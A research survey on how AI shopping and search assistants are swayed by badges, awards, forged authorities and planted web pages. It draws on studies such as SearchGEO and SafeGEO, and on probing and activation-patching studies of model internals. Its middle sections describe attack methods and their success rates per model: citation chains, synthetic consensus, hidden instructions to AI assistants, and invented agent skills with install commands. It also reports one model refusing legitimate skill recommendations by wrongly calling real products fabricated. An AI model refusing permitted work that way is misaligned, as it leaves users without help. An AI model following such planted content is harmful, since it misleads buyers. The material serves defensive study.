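Signalling theory predicts this result when a claim is equally easy for every seller to make, but it doesn't explain why only one of the five models exaggerated so much. The instructions also had an effect. In a shorter test on Amazon, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when an added sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned. Telling them that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made the exaggeration worse. A vendor who profits from exaggeration has little reason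 to add the sentence that limits it.

These claims were about features, not endorsements, and the buyers saw no reviews, usage counts or vendor names that might have helped them. But a false endorsement is just as easy to write and harder to disprove by running the product. Tang and colleagues suggest that a store could publish its own records of each tool's output beside the vendor's description.

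### What a shop's badge is worth

A badge can do a similar job if the shop bases it on data that sellers can't write. Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty (2022), in *These Deals Won't Last!*, examined what badges reflect in practice by collecting search results from 12 shopping sites in India twice a day for 45 days in 2021. About 43% of the 62,889 products had a badge at some point.

Best-seller and similar badges did reflect popularity. On all five sites with the necessary data, the number of customer ratings separated badged products from the rest better than price, discount or average rating did. "Amazon's Choice" also tracked the number of ratings more closely than any other factor measured. A model that rewards both the badge and the review count, as the models in ACES did, may therefore be counting the same popularity twice.

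Scarcity badges were less reliable. 46 products across three of the sites carried a "few left" badge in all 90 collections. GPT-4o's low price-equivalent for "Only a few left in stock" therefore seems sensible.

The audit also found that products without badges had higher average ratings on FirstCry, a site for baby products, and found a similar pattern elsewhere. This comparison combined every type of badge, including those for sales and new arrivals, so it doesn't show that best-seller badges are a bad sign. Different sites seldom gave the same product the same type of badge. Of the products that had a given type of badge on Amazon or its rival Snapdeal, 1.6% had it on both. That figure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts products that only one of the two sites sold.

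An assistant has good reason to follow a badge when the shop computes it from its own records and it measures something the buyer cares about. A best-seller badge is a fair sign that a phone case isn't terrible, but it is a much weaker reason to choose a sleep supplement, because most buyers couldn't tell whether the pills worked. The shop may also have its own interests. Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty cite evidence that Amazon's recommendations may favour its own brands, and note that sellers don't know how Amazon chooses products for "Amazon's Choice".

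The same words deserve less weight in the seller's description. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be based on sales records or made up, and an assistant that receives the page as plain text may be unable to tell whether the shop or the seller wrote it. A well-known brand has some reason to be truthful because it risks a fine or a lawsuit, but a seller who can close an account and open another has less. A dishonest seller takes even less risk with "Recommended by audio experts", because it names no one who could deny it.

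## Experiments with forged authorities and false agreement

In the shopping experiments, the claims appeared in a product's own listing. A seller can also publish pages that seem to come from someone else, such as a research institute, a reviewer or forum users. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted such pages in search results and counted how often 13 models recommended what the pages promoted. They call the test SearchGEO.

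The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question they saved real Google results and invented a product or service to promote. A model could search any number of times before answering. Its first search returned the saved list of up to ten results, in which the researchers had replaced either the top result or the top three with planted pages. If the model then searched for something quite different, it got live results with no planted pages.

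GPT-5.4-mini drafted the planted pages to match the depth and tone of the real results. The background facts were accurate, and only the claims about the promoted product were false. People then edited the pages to remove signs of machine writing.

Three conditions tested signs of credibility. The model saw a single forged authority, a synthetic consensus among three different types of page that didn't mention one another, or a *citation chain*, in which two planted pages cited a forged authority. Three others tested technical tricks: hidden text that gave the model instructions, hidden text that stated a false finding, and a search snippet that promoted the product although the page never mentioned it.

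GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers. It counted an attack as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat. After the researchers corrected one of its labels by hand, none of the 572 runs without planted pages contained such a recommendation, so the planted pages must have caused the successes.

### Evidence worked better than commands

The success rate averaged 14.2% for a forged authority, 24.8% for synthetic consensus and 37.2% for a citation chain. For hidden instructions it was 0.3%.

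| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | All six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
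| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column understates the danger because it includes the three technical tricks, which seldom worked. In the three conditions with signs of credibility, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product 55% of the time. Each figure in the other columns is based on 44 questions, so one answer changes it by 2.3 percentage points. Synthetic consensus beat the citation chain on two Gemini models by only one answer and three answers, though Chen and colleagues treat the result as meaningful.

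Hidden commands and hidden false evidence need different defences. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time, and false findings hidden in the same way succeeded 18.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which deals mainly with commands.

The citation chain's success rate also varied with the subject of the question. It was 65.7% on consumer technology, 42.0% on law, 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance. Models may answer questions about health and money more cautiously, or may have learned more of the standard advice on them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

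All these rates are for planted pages that were already in the search results, and in the main experiment they were at the top. A real seller would have to get them there first, so the rates don't predict how often such a campaign would work. About 30% of the real results contained only a snippet, which may also have made the planted pages look better supported than the real ones.

The judging is another weak point. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the judge on every answer in a sample, but those answers all came from GPT-5.4-mini, which had recommended only two invented products in the main experiment. The sample therefore barely tested how well the judge recognises a recommendation. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the planted pages to check whether the results depended on one model's writing. They retested these only on GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly all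 of the planted pages.

### Effects short of a recommendation

A planted page can influence an answer that doesn't recommend its product. The judge scored each answer from 0 (matched a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopted the planted claim), and the researchers subtracted the score of the same model's answer without planted pages. Among failed citation-chain attacks, 15.0% moved the answer by at least 0.3, compared with 2.5% of failed hidden instructions. Hidden instructions had almost no effect on recommendations, so much of that 2.5% is probably random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall figure of 3.0% is therefore not clear evidence that the pages influenced it.

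Asking a model to check its own answer is unlikely to help much. In the consumer technology cases, the models rated the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. When they had recommended the invented product, their average rating was 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini, which rated the same answers without being told whether there had been an attack, gave them 0.30. When the attack had failed, the ratings differed by only 0.05.

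Searching more did not reliably protect models from the attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, 4.9 times per case, but still recommended the invented product in 9.1% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched once and seems to have relied on its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched about twice, often noted that some pages might be coordinated, and answered from the others.

### Several sources or several copies

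Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating one forged authority two or three times made almost no difference.

They conclude that the diversity of sources persuades the model, but their results could occur even if agreement between pages had no effect of its own. If each page had an independent 39% chance of persuading the model, two pages would succeed 63% of the time and three 77% of the time, and the observed rates are no higher. The added pages also differed in type and content, so each may have given the model a new reason to recommend the product.

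The result for copies seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating one social media user's table was enough to reverse models' preference for government records. Several differences in design could explain this. Their models had to choose between two equally plausible facts about fictional things, and two of the three documents contained the repeated table. Gemini 3 Flash could recommend any product, had at least seven real results to draw on and may have been trained on text about the established brands. Schuster and colleagues also measured changes in probability, which can be large without changing a written answer, and used open-weight models that had to answer without reasoning first.

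An experiment in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests that both the model and the task matter. The researchers wrote 80 false statements about invented people and attributed them to invented news outlets. Four models judged whether each statement was true. Without a report, they accepted at most 1% of the statements. The table shows how many they accepted when given a report.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
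|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled Gemini 3 Flash. Three differently worded reports convinced it every time, while three copies had no statistically clear effect. Copies that carried different outlets' names were very persuasive to the two small models. Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and repeating a table from the same user swayed it. Here, three copies from one outlet never convinced it, so the task must explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments.

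More copies sometimes lowered acceptance. After ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the statements and phi4 50%, well below their rates after three. When identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%, less than when the outlets were invented. A person might also find it odd if three rival newsrooms published the same words.

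None of this shows that a model can tell whether sources are independent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models favoured several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over separate, independent pieces. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions. Copies did not sway Gemini 3 Flash, but reworded copies therefore might, and a language model can reword them at almost no cost. Networks that produce content for AI assistants already exist, and *GEOHunter* (2026) maps one of them.

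Telling a model that its sources share an origin can make it too sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the statements when it saw a single report, but none when it saw three copies and a note that they came from one source. It rejected true statements about invented people in the same way. If it had counted the copies as one source, it would have treated them like the single report.

Some newer models can weigh related reports very well when they are told how reliable each report is and how strongly reports from the same source are correlated, though web pages seldom provide these figures. Shao and colleagues gave models this information, then told them to count only the earliest report from each source. In 744 problems where the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. When given the instruction,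 they followed it every time, and their answers got worse. The instruction helped GPT-6 Luna, which followed it in only 165 of the problems.

### The cost of suspicion

A model could score 0% in SearchGEO by rejecting every unfamiliar product, including good ones. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of error in a separate test on "skills", add-ons that let an AI agent perform new tasks. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten high-stakes situations such as payroll and trading. A bad recommendation can do immediate harm, because the answer may include a command that installs the add-on.

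With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although both are real. GPT-5.4-mini gave a suitable answer every time. When three planted pages agreed on an invented skill, Claude refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill in all ten and supplied the exact installation command.

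GPT-5.4-mini scored almost perfectly in the main experiment, but here it accepted invented OpenClaw skills in all 26 cases across the different kinds of attack, including hidden text. It may have resisted the earlier attacks by relying on what it already knew, and had too little knowledge of these add-ons to do the same. It also accepted invented skills in 11 of 12 cases for two other agent systems, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted them in 10 of 12.

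Claude seems to have been overly suspicious in a narrower range of cases. It didn't reject the real product in any of three clean cases for another agent or eight for ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill only had to read information, such as listing flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped denying that the system was legitimate but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't count false rejections in the main experiment, so it isn't known whether Claude's 0.0% there also came with rejections of real products.

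### A warning in the instructions

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. The instructions were to rank evidence by type of source, require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

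The prompt was least effective against the most elaborate deception, the citation chain. On Gemini 3 Flash, it lowered the success rate of synthetic consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%, but the citation chain's rate rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, possibly because three planted pages appear to meet the prompt's demand for two or three independent sources. A model that can't judge independence may trust the pages because they seem to pass that test. The researchers didn't measure whether the prompt made models reject legitimate products more often.

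The software around a model can affect its resistance to forged authorities more than a warning does. When Gemini 3 Flash ran inside OpenClaw's standard setup, the success rate of a forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The same setup lowered the rate for the other two models. Chen and colleagues don't know which part of the setup was responsible, but a company can't assume that a model tested on its own will be equally resistant inside a product.

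### Awards and expert language on sellers' pages

Unlike SearchGEO, *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested awards, among other cues that the researchers added to sellers' pages. They wrote 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and air purifiers. Each request came with about 20 candidate products and 22 documents, collected with ChatGPT's shopping research tool. The researchers replaced the product and company names with invented ones so that a model couldn't use a brand's reputation.

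For each request, they picked three products that weren't among the best matches, and 97% of these failed at least one of the user's explicit requirements. They then rewrote one page from the seller of one of these products and left the other documents truthful. So a model that promoted the product was usually recommending something that didn't meet the user's requirements, unlike in the experiments with identical items.

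The researchers compared each altered page with a truthful one of the same length and layout. The table shows how often the flawed product was among the model's top three recommendations.

| Change to the seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful page) | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| Awards and popularity | 42.2% | 28.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% |
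| Independent or authoritative appearance | 47.3% | 49.1% | 83.1% | 54.4% |
| Expert- or test-sounding language | 52.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| False claim to meet the requirement | 44.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 56.8% |
| Flaw left out | 68.9% | 55.3% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| Formatting as a ready-made answer | 62.5% | 72.8% | 85.6% | 70.9% |
| Instruction to AI assistants | 19.2% | 21.7% | 83.2% | 42.4% |

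Awards and popularity had less effect than an authoritative appearance or expert-sounding language on all four models. The effect was still large, even though the test was designed so that the page with the awards still stated the product's flaw. The standard prompt also told the models to take such flaws seriously and not to rely on vague marketing language.

The figure reflects more than the effect of an award, because the researchers combined awards with claims about popularity and wide adoption. The new lines also replaced more cautious ones, such as a reminder to compare the product with others, so removing them may explain some of the effect. When a page already had the format of a ready-made answer, claims about awards and popularity added about 17 points on Gemma but less than 4 on each of the other models.

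Wen, Liu and colleagues describe a request for a baby monitor that works without a cloud connection. With truthful pages, Gemma ranked one monitor 15th because it needed the cloud. After popularity claims and answer-style formatting were added to the seller's page, Gemma ranked the monitor first and called it "a practical fit", while noting in the same response that the seller controlled the page. The researchers chose this case because the attack worked, so it doesn't show how often a model notices the seller's interest and ignores it. In their wider analysis, Gemma often ranked a flawed product in the top three even when it recognised the flaw. This happened in 59% of those responses, compared with 93% of the responses that missed the flaw.

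The good products mostly stayed on the list. Across the eight most realistic kinds of page, which combined several cues, Gemma's top three included the flawed product 79.6% of the time, but they also included at least one of the best products in 67.9% of cases, compared with 71.2% with truthful pages. A user who compared all three might still choose well, but the first suggestion failed a stated requirement 75.6% of the time, up from 16.9%.

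*SafeGEO*'s results on Gemma and Qwen support SearchGEO's finding that cues resembling evidence can be more effective than instructions. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, an instruction worked about as well as awards, and on Devstral it worked better. The standard prompt told all the models to ignore instructions in the sources, so the comparison probably understates how well an instruction would work on a model without that warning.

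The studies differ on whether a page's position in the results matters. SearchGEO found no clear effect. The success rate for three agreeing pages was 77% at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Each group had about 44 cases, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the much larger SafeGEO test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the flawed product reached the top three 75.9% of the time when the seller's page came first and 58.4% when it came last.

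Success rates are much higher in SafeGEO than in SearchGEO, even for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was tested in both. But the models in SafeGEO had to name three products from a fixed list with no familiar brands. SafeGEO's labels are also imperfect. GPT-5.5 decided whether each product met each requirement, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 79% and 75% of a sample. The reviewers agreed with each other on 77%, so many cases must have been hard to settle from the documents. That uncertainty can't explain jumps of 40 points or more, because the truthful and altered pages had the same labels.

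Wen, Liu and colleagues also tried five defences. The most effective one had the model list the important claims about each product, with the evidence for and against them, before ranking anything. This lowered the flawed product's rate from 79.6% to 49.9% on Gemma, from 78.3% to 39.1% on Qwen, from 90.9% to 73.2% on Devstral and from 72.6% to 46.8% on DeepSeek. Asking for reasons and citations without this check helped only Gemma, and made its overall ranking much worse. An extra warning about instructions in the sources changed little. Even with the best defence, Gemma still put the flawed product in its top three 53% of the time when pages combined popularity claims with answer-style formatting.

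## Measurements inside the models

In the *SafeGEO* shopping tests, Gemma often ranked a product in its top three even when it had detected the product's flaw. A model may rely on a weak source because it fails to detect the weakness, or despite detecting it. A note saying that an award is lax therefore helps only if the model would act on it.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze et al., 2026) separates these two failures in a test with news sites, using only the models' answers. A site's popularity and its reliability both had only small effects on those answers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether the model holds information about a weakness that its answer doesn't use.

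### Impossible statistics in a message thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, combined both approaches. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a single estimate. In one scenario, the number was the share of customers a company keeps. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put it at 80% to 85%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The other two scenarios were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

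The researchers varied how the analyst's message supported its figure. In one version, the analyst described a sound method covering 2,400 accounts and gave a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. Another described the same method but gave an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of 2,400 gives an interval about 4 percentage points wide, so a width of 0.06 points is impossible. Other versions gave no statistics, no method, or jargon from an unsuitable kind of analysis.

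The *Source Preference Index* measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others).

The score is 0 if the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the impossible interval "suspicious" and then settled on 52% to 55%. The other sources averaged 82.3% and the analyst's figure was 49%, so an estimate of 55% scores (55 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or 0.82, and 52% scores 0.91.

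When the analyst was the only dissenter, describing a sound method moved the models most of the way to the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, though Pradhan and Goley argue that they should add nothing. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so the models were not simply rewarding technical language.

### Which flaws the models noticed

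The researchers also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the table shows both how often the model identified the specific flaw as a reviewer and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimates in the thread. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Scenario | Identified the flaw in the message alone | Influence with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
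|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

The 74% average therefore combines different kinds of failure. In the advertising scenario, the models mostly failed to notice that the analyst's p-value was lower than the study design allowed. No model identified this more than 23% of the time.

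In the retention scenario, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the analyst influenced Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 about as much with the impossible interval as with no statistics. This is close to how the researchers say a rational reader should respond.

The disease scenario is the best evidence that models detect a flaw and don't act on it. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that were too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Five of the six models identified the problem at least 75% of the time, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was the impossible 0.97 than when it was a valid 0.71.

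The reviewer's task may exaggerate what the models would notice unprompted. The task was to look for problems, and all six models also criticised every valid claim. In the thread, the models that showed their reasoning seldom questioned the disease figure.

The models questioned the retention figure more often. The three Claude models did so in 15% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those trials. This differs from the say-do gap in paper recommendations, where prestige influenced choices without appearing in the explanations. Here, the explanations mentioned the problem. Endorsing the analyst despite the problem isn't always a mistake, because a reader might treat the interval as a typo and still trust the method.

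Some threads hinted at a conflict of interest, for example by mentioning that an advertising agency wanted a larger contract on the strength of its results. These hints changed the index by an average of only 0.018, compared with 0.445 for a sound method with valid statistics. An assistant may likewise be little affected by a line saying that a list's publisher sells one of the products, though an explicit disclosure might have more effect than these hints.

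### A checklist of the exact checks

Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley then gave them a checklist that named the relevant checks, such as whether an interval was too narrow for the sample size. No ordinary user would know which checks to list, so this tested the best a prompt might do. The table shows the index before and after the checklist, averaged over the three scenarios.

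| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The checklist helped the models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, since the gap in trust between the two widened in all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, for instance. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced general distrust instead of discrimination. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did become much less trusting of valid statistics, but Qwen and OLMo became more trusting of impossible ones.

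### What a linear probe can read

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* tests whether those lists contain a particular piece of information by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. To set the weights, Pradhan and Goley took the difference between the model's average list for threads with a sound method and its average list for threads with unsuitable jargon.

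A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising particular words. They used two open-weight models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

The probe for the style of methodology scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. Message length may explain part of these scores, since the jargon messages were shorter, but OLMo's score was still 0.79 after the researchers removed the effect of length. Probes for telling valid numbers from impossible ones scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models saw the message alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when they saw it in the thread. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the thread suppresses the signal for valid numbers.

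The evidence for suppression is weaker than those scores suggest. The scores for the message alone count a consistently wrong probe as informative. Probes trained on the disease scenario ranked every retention and advertising example backwards, so the models seem to have had no general representation of an impossible number even before the thread was added. Even with the thread added, a probe within the retention scenario could still tell impossible intervals from valid ones in OLMo, with a score of 0.995, though it may have detected only the extra digits in figures such as 74.97.

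### What causal tracing adds

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Causal tracing* tests whether the model uses it. Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the analyst's description and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring the model's original internal numbers one layer at a time. If the first digit of the estimate is normally 5, becomes 8 with the noise and returns to 6 after a layer is restored, that layer has recovered two thirds of the effect.

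In Qwen, repairing the analyst's words in the early and middle layers recovered much of the effect. In the later layers, the repair worked only at the position where the answer begins, so the information had already moved there. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, as might be expected when the messages differ by only a few characters. But the researchers also found no part of the model that pushed the estimate back when the numbers were impossible.

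The researchers made the models answer immediately in these tests, so the results don't show what happens during long reasoning. However, the four models that could answer with or without reasoning gave impossible and valid statistics similar weight in both modes, which is consistent with these results.

OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training. Its ability to reject unsuitable jargon improved from the first stage to the last, but its ability to reject impossible numbers stayed close to zero. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training does little to teach a model to check them. If so, relying on a sound-looking method would be a learned shortcut, like relying on the shop names in Song and colleagues' training experiment.

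### Where a newspaper's reputation takes effect

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed only the newspaper's name or logo at the top. For each screenshot, they asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the models' scores for "yes" and "no".

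Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned "yes", meaning credible, a probability of 99.8% when given the name of the *New York Times* and 1% when given that of the *National Enquirer*, a US tabloid. Its ranking of all eight outlets mostly matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets (a correlation of 0.88). The largest error was for the *Daily Mail*, which has a low rating on the site but which the model gave an 81% probability of being credible.

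The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, a well-sourced one and a poor one with anonymous sources and sensational language. Even the poor version came out as credible under a respected outlet's name (83%), while the good version did not under a tabloid's name (27%). The model could still distinguish the two versions. When it was asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, its response depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

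Liao and Cao interpret this as deference to the outlet over the evidence. But their main question was about the news source, and one badly sourced article is a poor reason to stop trusting Reuters, so it would be sensible for a model to answer mainly from the outlet's reputation. That would be a mistake if a user had asked whether the article's claims were well supported.

To find where the reputation takes effect, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies internal numbers from one run into another. They ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page and an *Enquirer* page with the same article and layout, then copied the numbers at the final position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying at any of the first 18 of the 28 layers moved the *Enquirer*'s credibility by no more than 5% of the gap between the two outlets. The shift was 37% at layer 19, 54% at layer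 20 and 85% at layer 21. A model from another family, InternVL3-8B, showed a similar jump at about the same relative depth.

In these layers, information about the reputation reaches the position from which the model answers. The researchers copied the numbers at only that position, so the model may store its information about the *Enquirer* somewhere else.

They also took a pattern that the model associates with low credibility and added it, at layer 20, to the pages of respected outlets. The gap between respected and tabloid outlets shrank by 41%, and the probability of "yes" for a poor article under a respected name fell from 83% to 32%. The pattern had a weaker effect in the same direction on seven outlets not used to find it. These results show that the model uses the pattern, but adding it doesn't fix misplaced trust, because it lowered the model's trust in the better newspapers and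 didn't correct the *Daily Mail*'s rating. Telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet shrank the gap by 89%.

### From reputations to endorsements

Neither study tested an award. Liao and Cao came closest by comparing articles that cited a named expert with articles that cited an anonymous source. Across seven models, this difference had at most 16% as much effect as the article's quality, while the outlet's name had more effect than quality in five of the models. The mechanism behind the effect of newspapers' names may therefore not explain why "Recommended by audio experts" works on shopping models.

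Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested a general endorsement, a note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. With the note added, seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. In three open-weight models, the researchers removed the component of the internal numbers that distinguished prompts with the note from those without it. The models then followed the note 64 to 78 percentage points less often. When the note appeared in a block of retrieved documents, as it might in an assistant that searches, the drop was only about 20 to 31 points. The researchers didn't test whether the altered models could still benefit from a source that was right.

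The evidence is mixed on whether models have a general setting for trust that a developer could turn down. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) computed the average internal difference between answers in an expert's style and answers in a novice's. Subtracting this difference made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. But in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), adding the average effect of a physician's hint changed at most 7% of answers, while adding the effect computed for each question changed 63% to 82%. This suggests that much of the hint's influence depends on the question.

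These measurements require access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can make them only on open-weight models. The models in these studies had at most about 32 billion parameters. Developers of closed assistants could make the same measurements on their own models, and might use them to detect when an answer hides a disagreement between sources. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) predicted almost perfectly from a small Qwen model's internal numbers which of two conflicting documents its answer would follow. When they asked the model to describe any conflict before answering, it did so only 35% of the time.

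## What deployed assistants cite

Outside researchers can study closed assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews by recording which pages they cite, though these are only a small part of what the assistants retrieve. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent shopping questions to ChatGPT through OpenAI's developer API, its searches returned an average of 37 pages per question and its answers cited three.

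Assistants also cite very different pages from one another, so an audit of one is a poor guide to another. For the same question, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had only 5.4% of their cited domains in common on average, and in 77% of comparisons they had none. Editorial and product-review sites made up 57% of the domains ChatGPT cited but 25% of those in AI Overviews, which cited a more even mix of reviews, social media, retailers and manufacturers.

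### What counts as a good source

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) judged each source by its website's reputation, using a 0-to-1 score that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 of which produced an AI Overview. The pages cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, while the ordinary results on the same first page averaged 0.61.

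The overviews' sources scored higher than the first page as a whole because lower-ranked results reduced the page's average. The first three ordinary results averaged 0.75, slightly more than the overviews' sources for the same searches. Half of all first-page links went to social platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. The audit provides little evidence about product recommendations, because the score covers few brand-owned sites and only 23 of the overviews answered shopping searches.

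*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used two checklists that health researchers use to compare AI Overviews' sources with ordinary search results for 3,103 medical questions. The checklists cover criteria such as authorship, disclosure and how current the information is. Ordinary search results did slightly better on four of six measures and about equally well on the other two.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the broadest definition, scoring 3,996 sources from 12 systems on relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, ownership, author, domain authority and layout. GPT-5's sources scored 89 out of 100 overall, compared with 80 for Google's top five results. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

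After the researchers graded 45 pages by hand, a language model assigned the *SourceBench* scores based on the pages' content. It gave high marks for a named author with credentials, references to primary sources and a neutral tone, all of which a fake authority can imitate. Neither *SourceBench* nor the checklists can detect undisclosed payments.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) raises another objection, that such schemes treat quality as a fixed property of a page. A phone maker's website is an excellent source for the battery's size but a poor one for whether the phone is the best on the market.

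Even a good source doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. The quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. The true rate may be closer to 5%, because the researchers couldn't read the social media posts that some overviews cited.

### Sites where anyone can post

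A site's reputation is even weaker evidence of a page's reliability if anyone can publish there. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten Chinese and American assistants in March 2026. On average, ordinary users could post on 8.2 of an assistant's ten most-cited domains, though not every cited page on those domains was a user post. The researchers then tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms. On 15 of them, both steps were easy or moderately difficult, and most platforms reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review.

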